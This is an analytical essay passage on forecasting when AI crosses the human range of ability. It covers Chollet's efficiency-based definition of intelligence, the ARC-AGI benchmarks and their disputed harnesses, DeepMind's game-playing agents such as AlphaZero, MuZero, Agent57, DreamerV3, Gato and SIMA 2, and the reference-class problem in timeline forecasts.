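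OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had some of the same weakness. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to beat it.

Researchers in the 1970s expected that a computer would need general intelligence to become a chess champion, because people use general abilities, such as planning and several kinds of learning, to play chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. We can't infer the same about Deep Blue, because its designers learned what it needed to know about chess and built that knowledge into it.

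If this is right, the 49 years that chess took measure how long people needed to build a good chess player, and general learning ability may have hardly changed in that time. This is a problem for both Grace's inference from slow crossings and Yudkowsky's from AlphaGo Zero, which played far more practice games than any person could.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains skill over a range of tasks, given what it already knows and how much it practises. Roughly, each task contributes

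skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the total. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during practice. Chollet averages the result over all the tasks in the range, giving more weight to the tasks that people value more.

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the final test departs from the practice. It is how much of the program needed for the test is left unexplained by the shortest program that would have done perfectly on the practice examples. If that shortest program would pass the test unchanged, the difficulty is zero. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A program that stores both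 numbers and copies the label of the nearer one gets the answer right, but it is longer.

Chollet also imagines two learners who take the same 100-lesson course. One has learned enough after 10 lessons, and the other needs all 100. The fast learner's last 90 lessons don't count as experience, because they contained nothing new for it.

As a made-up example, suppose each lesson counts as one unit of experience and both learners start with 10 units of prior knowledge. The fast learner needs 10 lessons, for a total of 20, and the slow one needs 100, for a total of 110. If they reach the same skill on a task of the same difficulty, the fast learner scores 5.5 times as high, whereas a test of skill alone would rate them equal. But if the fast learner had started with 100 units of prior knowledge, its total would also be 110, and its faster learning would be due entirely to its head start.

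Nobody can calculate these scores for real systems, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet offers the definition as a guide to building better tests and doesn't claim it is the only valid one. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence.

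### Three versions of a test

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. As *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes it, the solver usually sees two to five pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. The puzzles need only knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be counted. People take about 30 seconds per task.

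The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests and hold contests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 to find out whether AI could handle more complex reasoning. Its puzzles look the same as the earlier ones, but their rules have several steps or depend on what a symbol means within the puzzle. To make sure the tasks were solvable, the foundation tried them on more than 400 untrained people. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about five minutes per task.

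ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The first two versions gave the solver all the information it needed, but in this one it has to explore, choose a goal and plan. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

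*ARC-AGI-3* scores each level by dividing the median number of actions among people who completed it by the number the AI takes, then squaring the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. Counting actions measures practice much more directly than earlier tests did, but it doesn't measure prior knowledge, the other quantity that Chollet's formula divides by.

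The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if as few as two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. The baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed it, so an AI that matches the baseline does better than a typical member of the public on the harder games.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the tasks, using a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Four years later, the best contest entry reached 53.5% by continuing to train on each new task during the test. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that making language models far larger over the same period barely helped on its own.

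The big change came in December 2024 with OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden tasks for $2,680, or about $27 a task.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | About 20% | – |
| 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% | – |
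| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 | 75.7% | – |
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | – | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The contest entries and the company models were tested on different hidden tasks, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Even so, AI took about six years to go from 20% to 98.5% on the first test, but only 18 months to go from 3% to 95.8% on the second.

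Costs also fell. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per ARC-AGI-2 task and that the year's contest winner, which scored 24%, cost 20 cents per task. Contest entries must run offline under tight limits on computing power, yet they improved almost as much as the company models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

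### The two setups for ARC-AGI-3

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Scores since then have depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model remembers.

ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company, and the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The provider adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long conversations.

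| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The second harness followed a dispute in July. OpenAI complained in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the official software discarded its model's reasoning after each action and cut off the older part of the conversation. OpenAI trains its models to use this information, and its own products keep it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for every model makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses.

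Memory mattered more than thinking time. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every reasoning setting, including none, while its scores with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

The standard harness's score is better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapter's score seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players can remember why they made their last move. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for declaring the arrival of AGI based on the higher score. However, the adapter supplies general-purpose memory and no hints about the games, so it differs from the task-specific prompts and training that Chollet objects to in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

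With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they completed.

### Whether AI has become a fast learner

These results may mean that AI's ability to learn crossed the human range quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests people and AI on games they have never seen, and the best AI score rose from under 1% to the human baseline in just over five months. If learning ability drives general capability, this rise could predict how quickly general capability will cross the human range better than decades of chess ratings can.

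GPT-6 Astra's play supports this reading. ARC Prize found that the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them down in a shorthand it had invented, and used them to plan its moves. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in the games it could solve.

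But the five months are not comparable to the crossing times for chess or Go, because they count only from March 2026, when ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3. The foundation designs each version to be easy for people and hard for current AI, so AI scores start near zero on every version, however much AI has already learned. If we treat all three versions as measures of one ability, AI already had some of that ability in 2020 and took at least six years to reach the human baseline on the newest version.

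The scoring rule also makes the rise look steeper. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human, so an AI that completed every level just within this limit would score only about 4%. But the effect is probably small for the leading models, because they tend either to fail a level or to complete it efficiently.

The other reading is that any test becomes a narrow domain once developers optimize for it. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* described the first version this way in November 2025. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones. Very little in the real test is then new to the model. The winner of the 2025 contest openly used artificial puzzles in training.

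*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the leading models had also trained on material from the earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. While solving a puzzle that consisted only of numbers, Google's Gemini 3 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt didn't mention them. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from that training.

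The same paper has a clearer example of skill that came from outside the model. Researchers who had seen three of the public games wrote a harness to help models play. On a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness helped where the researchers' strategies happened to fit the game, but it did not make the model better at learning.

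Success on one version of the test also doesn't guarantee success on the next. In ARC Prize's *Results*, two models from autumn 2026 scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling scored 2.55% and Sonnet 72.44%. This gap would be surprising if ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to learn. The harness could explain part of the gap, since *Results* doesn't separate the two setups, and the adapter alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.5% to 98% at its low reasoning setting.

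ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practise for than the earlier versions. Its hidden games outnumber the 25 public ones by more than four to one and use different mechanics. Models from three companies scored above 97% within about ten weeks of each other. Developers could still have trained their models on many invented games, and outsiders can't see what they trained on. But a model that learned to handle unfamiliar games from such practice would have acquired a broader skill than AlphaGo Zero did, even if that skill was limited to small games with fixed rules.

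Prior knowledge is a more basic problem for the first reading. A language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and in Chollet's formula any relevant text counts against the model. In 2019, Chollet wrote that developers should not use a test like his on systems with much more built-in knowledge than people are born with. GPT-6 Astra needs little practice in a new game, but this may be because it starts with so much knowledge, like the learner with 100 units.

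Small models trained from scratch do much worse. The model in Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* learned only from the puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a larger model, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. Both had far less computing power than a leading model, so they don't show what learning from scratch could achieve at full scale.

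Someone asking whether AI learns as efficiently as a child should count everything the model absorbed in training, but someone forecasting general capability has less reason to. Deep Blue's chess knowledge helped it only at chess, so each new task would have required building in new knowledge. If a developer can instead train a system once on knowledge that helps with thousands of tasks, that system may pick up new work quickly even though its initial training was inefficient.

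ARC Prize takes a middle position. In September, in a post that Chollet reviewed, the foundation called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" and said that it had passed the bar set by ARC-AGI-3, but that this didn't make it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after the model succeeded. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise calls the model a genuine advance but expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks. He thinks the key question is how robustly it can model new situations.

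The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can both apply known ideas and come up with new ones. Developers will have had little chance to practise on the new format, so if models that have mastered ARC-AGI-3 do well immediately, that would be strong evidence that they have learned how to learn. Low scores would be harder to interpret, because ARC Prize chooses tasks that current models fail.

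## One algorithm mastering several domains

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether one model can learn many unfamiliar games. DeepMind had pursued a similar goal since the mid-2010s with programs that learn by playing. DeepMind's results help a forecaster judge whether a method that has mastered one domain will master the next sooner.

Generality can mean several things in this work:

- A reusable algorithm can learn many tasks, but researchers train a separate system on each one.
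- A multi-task system does many tasks with a single set of weights, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns.
- Transfer occurs when training on one task improves performance on another.

A system can have one of these without the others. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) points out that many well-known game-playing programs use the same design for every game but different weights. Researchers don't have to invent a new method for each game, but the program has to learn each game from scratch. Only transfer reduces the practice a new task takes.

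### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a reusable algorithm. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) adapted AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), mainly by removing parts that suited only Go.

Besides dropping the sampling method based on Go's symmetry, DeepMind made AlphaZero's network estimate the expected result of a game, which allows for draws, instead of the chance of winning, as AlphaGo Zero's did. AlphaGo Zero generated practice games with its best network so far, and a new network had to win 55% of its games against that one to replace it. AlphaZero has a single network that it updates continually. DeepMind also stopped tuning the search for each game, except for the amount of random noise that makes the program try unusual moves. That amount depends on how many legal moves a typical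 position has.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random play:

| Game | Training time | Practice games | Time to overtake an earlier program | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
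| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

The training times are short because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the practice games in parallel. A single chip would have needed about five years for chess and 19 for Go. At Go, AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days and was weaker than the version trained for 40 days.

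AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, relying on its network to pick out the promising ones. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it with being the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. However, its generality is limited. AlphaZero kept the built-in rules and board layout that Marcus had pointed out in AlphaGo Zero, and the trained chess network could not play shogi, so AlphaZero is not evidence of multi-task ability or transfer.

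### MuZero

AlphaZero uses the rules to work out where each move would lead, and most tasks outside board games have no complete set of rules. MuZero instead learns its own model of the game and plans with that. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

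pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns what the program has observed so far, o₁ to oₜ, into a list of numbers, s⁰. To simulate an action, a¹, the program uses g to predict the immediate reward, r¹, and a new list, s¹. For each list, f gives the probabilities of the possible next moves, p, and an estimate of the eventual result, v, as AlphaZero's network does for real positions. MuZero runs 800 of these simulations for each move in a board game and 50 in an Atari game, then chooses its real move from those the search visited most.

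MuZero later compares its predictions for up to five steps ahead with what happened in the game. It adjusts all three functions together to bring the predicted rewards closer to the real ones, the predicted values closer to the later results, and the predicted move probabilities closer to those from the search. The lists of numbers don't have to describe the board or the screen, so they can leave out anything that doesn't help with planning.

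MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Even when it searched for ten seconds a move, about 100 times longer than in training, MuZero played Go as well with its learned model as a program planning with the real rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. It beat the previous best program on 42 of them.

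This weakens Marcus's objection that AlphaGo Zero depended on having the rules built in. But MuZero still has to practise in the real game or a copy of it, and it used 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which would take more than ten years to play at normal speed. The method doesn't cover games with hidden information, such as poker. Planning also helped much less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because the learned models of Atari games were less accurate.

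### Agent57

MuZero had a high median score but failed completely on some games. It scored 27,469% on Beam Rider and did no better than random play on Venture. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) set out to build an algorithm that would beat the human benchmark on all 57 games.

Two kinds of game had caused most of the difficulty. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before scoring a single point, so a program that only repeats what has worked has nothing to repeat. In Skiing, the score arrives only at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so it is hard to tell which early turn was the mistake. A program needs to explore more in the first kind of game and look further ahead in the second, but settings that help with one game can badly hurt its performance in another.

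Agent57 therefore learns 32 ways of playing, each with its own pair of settings, β and γ. The program adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations to the game's own reward:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

A high β makes the agent explore more. The discount factor, γ, controls how far ahead the agent looks, because a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ as much as an immediate one. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing, while at 0.9999 it counts for about 90% as much as an immediate one.

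Before each attempt at a game, Agent57 uses a simple method to choose one of the 32 pairs of settings. The method favours pairs that recently led to high scores, but sometimes picks at random in case another has become better. In several games, Agent57 began with exploratory, short-sighted play and later moved to far-sighted play aimed at the score. In Skiing, it almost immediately settled on far-sighted play. When the researchers gave an older program this far-sighted setting in every game, it beat the human benchmark at Skiing but became unstable in other games.

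Agent57 beat the benchmark on all 57 games. It trained separately on each game, so it too is a reusable algorithm and not a multi-task system. Its mean score of 4,766% was lower than MuZero's 5,662%, but when the researchers capped each game's score at 100%, Agent57 averaged 100% and MuZero 89.9%. Which program is better at Atari in general therefore depends on how the scores are combined.

The last few games took far more practice than the rest. Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames each, or two to three years of continuous play. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or over 40 years. The benchmark was unusually demanding in Skiing, where the human score was 92% of the way from random play to the best possible score. In general, though, the benchmark may underestimate what people can do, so beating it doesn't mean AI has reached the top of the human range.

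Later work greatly reduced the amount of practice needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presented a program, MEME, that scored twice as high on Asteroids after 200 million frames as Agent57 had after 90 billion. The savings varied between games. On Alien, MEME's score after a billion frames was only a third of Agent57's.

### DreamerV3

Most reusable algorithms still need an expert to adjust their settings for each new kind of task. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), uses the same settings for every kind of task.

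Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment. MuZero's model predicts only what matters for planning, whereas DreamerV3's also learns to reconstruct the program's inputs. One network then learns to choose actions using short sequences of events simulated by the model, and another estimates how well each sequence is likely to turn out. Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 doesn't search ahead when it plays for real.

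Several techniques let one group of settings work across tasks with very different scores. For example, DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which turns a reward of 1 into about 0.7 and a reward of 1,000 into about 6.9. Without something like this, a learning rate that suits a game with small scores could make training fail in a game with large ones.

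*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports fuller results. DreamerV3 outperformed a wide range of specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. Each agent trained on a single graphics processor (GPU). Larger versions of DreamerV3 scored higher and needed less practice.

The hardest test was finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which involves collecting or making 12 items in order in a world that is different every time. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes. An earlier agent, VPT, learned to do this from recordings of people and further practice, using 720 GPUs for nine days. DreamerV3 used one GPU for nine days and no human data. Every trained copy found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time, though *TransDreamerV3*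 (2025) notes that DreamerV3 finds them only occasionally. The researchers also made blocks easier to break for DreamerV3, while VPT had to use a keyboard and mouse as people do.

DreamerV3 is the best evidence that an algorithm can work in a new domain without redesign, because Hafner and colleagues applied it to Minecraft with its default settings. But they trained a separate agent for each task, each with its own model of the world. Their 2023 paper leaves learning one such model across domains to future work.

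### Gato

Reed and colleagues at DeepMind built Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion weights that learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning photographs, holding simple conversations and stacking blocks with a real robot arm.

To make this possible, the researchers turned every kind of data into tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts. They split text into pieces of words, with 32,000 possible values, and each image into a sequence of small square patches. Button presses are already whole numbers, so they needed little conversion. The researchers compressed continuous quantities, such as the force at a robot's joint, into the range from −1 to 1 and then sorted each value into one of 1,024 bins. The network receives all this as one long sequence and learns to predict the next piece of text or the next action. A short demonstration at the start indicates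 which task to do.

On a scale where random play scores zero and an expert scores 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. The experts were mostly other AI programs that had each already learned one task by trial and error, and Gato learned by imitating recordings of them. Gato's breadth therefore came after these narrow successes and could not have sped them up.

Training on many domains also made Gato worse at Atari. It reached the average human score on 23 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Reed and colleagues think a larger Gato might close this gap. They had kept the network small so that it could control a robot in real time.

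"A Generalist Agent" tested for transfer by leaving four tasks out of the training data, then giving a smaller version of Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each. The paper compared this model with networks that had trained on less varied data or had no prior training.

- On balancing a pole and on a simulated robot assembly task, training on all the other data helped most. But training only on images and text gave no benefit for the pole, and made the assembly results worse.
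- In a three-dimensional maze, training on similar mazes was enough. Images and text helped too, perhaps because the mazes look fairly natural.
- On the Atari game Boxing, a network with no earlier training did best.

Gato's clearest success was much narrower. It had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and after 500 demonstrations of the new task it could stack blue on green 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded 0.5% of the time. Training on one stacking task helped a great deal with another, but Gato offers little evidence of transfer between distant domains. Two years later, *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024), which describes a similar system, said its authors knew of no work demonstrating such transfer in generalist agents.

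Work on software agents suggests that training specialists first can still help. *SEAgent* (2025) trained one agent directly on several computer programs, and that agent did worse than agents that each specialised in one. It then trained a single agent on the specialists' successful attempts and let it practise further. The new agent outperformed all the specialists together, a better result than Gato's, though this method also relied on training specialists first.

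### SIMA 2

SIMA 2 is also a multi-task system, but it starts from one of Google's Gemini models, already trained on vast amounts of text and images. The SIMA Team (2025) trained it mainly on recordings of people playing three-dimensional games. It sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse to follow instructions such as "gather wood".

On games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and almost as often as experienced players. It was still clearly worse than people at combat and gathering resources. Most of the tasks are short, and people sometimes failed because time limits were as short as three seconds, so these scores don't show that SIMA 2 can finish a game as well as a person.

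SIMA 2 shows more transfer than Gato did. All its gameplay training used English, yet it can follow instructions in French, German or Mandarin, and it chops down a tree when shown pictures of an axe and a tree. It can do this because the underlying model had learned these things before any gameplay training. SIMA Team also report that it performs well in games it has never played, including realistic worlds that another AI model generates in real time.

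SIMA 2 can improve in an unfamiliar world without the built-in score that MuZero and Agent57 required. One Gemini model suggests tasks, another judges SIMA 2's attempts, and SIMA 2 trains on the results. This works only if the judging model can recognise success.

### General-purpose models at chess

General methods have not always overtaken specialised ones. In 2026, general-purpose language models were still far worse at chess, the most studied domain in AI, than programs built for the game.

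| Player | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, April 2026 | 3652 | Computer rating list |
| Leela Chess Zero, April 2026 | 3444 | Computer rating list |
| DeepMind's chess network, without search, 2024 | 2895 | Lichess, fast games |
| Queen, a language model trained for chess, October 2026 | 2697 | Lichess |
| Two leading general-purpose models, October 2026 | About 2200 and 2070 | Lichess |
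| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, 2023 | About 1700 | Outside estimate |

The ratings for the engines, DeepMind's network and GPT-3.5 come from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Those for Queen and its two rivals, versions of Sol and Gemini, come from *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), which gives Queen an expected score of 97.4% against the weaker rival and 94.6% against the stronger. The scales differ, so only large gaps mean much, such as the gap of well over 1,000 points between Stockfish and the general-purpose models.

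Queen started from a language model but got much of its strength from training specifically in chess. Over seven rounds of this training, it learned from the results of searching ahead, and its rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

Other tests produced much lower estimates. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that only one of the models it rated, OpenAI's o3 at a low reasoning setting, was better than the average Chess.com user, who is rated 611. ChessBench (July 2026) concluded that leading models played like novices because they lost track of where the pieces were. It scored GPT-5.5 at 0.89 and Claude Fable 5 at 0.76 for keeping track of the board, compared with about 1 for anyone who knows the rules. The models played much better when the software tracked the position for them. Differences in what the software supplies may explain much of the disagreement between tests, as they did for ARC-AGI-3.

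General-purpose models have nonetheless improved at chess when measured against each other. In *Game Arena* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had a chess rating of 1325 in February, while o3 had 1009. These ratings apply only within that contest. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* attributes the models' play to pattern recognition and familiar ideas such as king safety, whereas Stockfish searches millions of positions a second.

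AI as a whole had crossed the human range in chess by 2006, but 20 years later no general-purpose model had done so by its own reasoning, which complicates the use of chess in a general forecast. The crossing is complete if general capability means having the best available program for each domain, but still under way if it means a single system that can do everything itself. A general-purpose model could run Stockfish, but that approach works only in domains where someone has already built a specialist program.

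### How much faster the later crossings were

AlphaZero took four hours to overtake Stockfish, but that is training time, like AlphaGo Zero's three days, so it can't be compared with the 49 years that chess programs took to cross the human range.

The calendar time between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero is a fairer measure. DeepMind went from mastering Go to mastering chess and shogi with nearly the same method in under two months. This didn't shorten the time AI first took to pass through the range of human ability in either game, because chess programs had overtaken the best humans 11 years earlier and shogi programs had recently begun to beat champions. AlphaZero improved on programs that were already strong and showed that the method could be reused.

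Atari provides a better test because many of the games were still unsolved when the first general method for them appeared. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, the program DQN was the first to reach human level on a large number of Atari games, in 2015. Agent57 reached that level on all 57 games in the set in 2020. The games had clear scores, few possible actions and perfect simulators, yet researchers needed five years and new ideas about exploration and delayed rewards to get from the easier games to the hardest. A method that works on most tasks of one kind may still need years of research before it works on the rest.

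Outside games, the main question is whether a new task can supply what the method needs:

| System | What stays the same between tasks | What a new task has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Algorithm | Complete rules, two opponents who can see everything, millions of practice games |
| MuZero | Algorithm | Fast practice with a score or a result, no hidden information |
| Agent57 | Algorithm | A score and up to 78 billion frames of practice |
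| DreamerV3 | Algorithm and settings | A reward and a safe place to practise |
| Gato | Weights | Recordings of an expert doing the task |
| SIMA 2 | Weights | A world it can control by keyboard and mouse, and sometimes another model to judge its attempts |

Suppose it takes ten years to design a method and one month to train it on a domain. Researchers who work on five domains one after another will take about 50 years if each domain needs a new method, but less than ten and a half years if one method works for all five. If the method doesn't work for the fifth domain and researchers must spend another ten years designing a new one, the total rises to about 20 years. Under both the capped average and the weakest-domain rule, the general crossing ends only when AI finishes its last domain. A reusable algorithm therefore brings that date forward only if it works in the last domain or frees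 researchers to start on that domain sooner.

People who expect fast progress towards general capability can point out that these systems have needed less and less from their designers. AlphaZero needed the rules in 2017, MuZero planned without them in 2019, DreamerV3 needed no retuning in 2023, and by 2025 SIMA 2 could practise without a built-in score. This trend makes the sceptics' list of missing features a poor guide to what AI will be unable to learn. But each step took about two years or more, and all these systems did most or all of their practice inside computers. DreamerV3 completed 58 days of practice in nine days, whereas a single robot practising in the real world would need the full 58 and might break things while it learned. Researchers could shorten that time by running several robots at once.

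Transfer from earlier domains could speed up progress in later ones, even where practice is slow. AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go did not improve its chess, and training on other Atari games did not help a smaller version of Gato play Boxing. But SIMA 2 learned French from text and could then use it in a game. A system that starts a new task with this much knowledge may need far less practice than one that starts from random play.

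## Foundation models and the choice of reference class

A system that applies knowledge from text to every new task may have little in common with a chess program, so a forecaster has to decide whether the history of chess programs still applies to it. A reference class is the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. Every new case belongs to many classes, which can lead to very different forecasts. For example, an insurer estimating how long a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons will live gets one answer from the records of smokers and another from the records of runners. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

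### Two forecasts for the same system

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Suppose that in May 2026 a forecaster tried to predict when this milestone would be reached.

One way to choose a reference class is to treat programming as another narrow domain. In the five games for which AI Impacts has estimates, AI took between 20 and 49 years to cross the human range, with a median of about 30. If we assume AI reached a beginner's level at programming in 2021, the year of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, a 30-year crossing would end in 2051.

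The other way is to extrapolate from successive language models. METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon at 80% success was 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the horizon doubles every four months and that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double a little over nine times, which would take about three years at that rate.

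| Reference class | Assumptions | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Game programs | 30-year crossing from 2021 | 2051 |
| Language models, slower trend | Horizon doubles every 5.5 months and must reach three years | 2031 |
| Language models, faster trend | Horizon doubles every 4 months and must reach one year | 2029 |

The slower trend uses the assumptions Kokotajlo held three months earlier. His actual median in April was mid-2028 because his group's model also allows the doublings to speed up.

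Changing the reference class moves the date by about two decades, compared with two years for changing the assumptions within the newer class. Those assumptions are still uncertain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The forecast from games also has weaknesses, because the 2021 start is a guess and replacing a company's programmers is a different milestone from beating a champion.

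### The case for a new class

The newer class gets its name from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report by more than a hundred researchers. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The researchers thought "language model" was too narrow, and that "general-purpose model" was misleading because such a model is unfinished until someone adapts it.

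"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (2021) describes the history of machine learning in terms of what developers could reuse. From the 1990s, they could use one learning algorithm for many applications, but for a task like recognising objects, experts still had to work out by hand which features of the data it should use. After about 2010, developers could also reuse the design of a neural network. With foundation models, they reuse the trained model itself. By 2021, almost all the best language-processing systems were adaptations of a few models, such as BERT and T5.

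This works because pretraining, the first stage of training, needs no labelled examples. BERT learned by filling in missing words, which can be done with text on any subject. An improvement to the shared model can raise performance in many domains at once. If it does, AI will start on different domains at closer dates, which removes much of the waiting that made the general crossing so long under the capped average. But every system built on the shared model also inherits its flaws.

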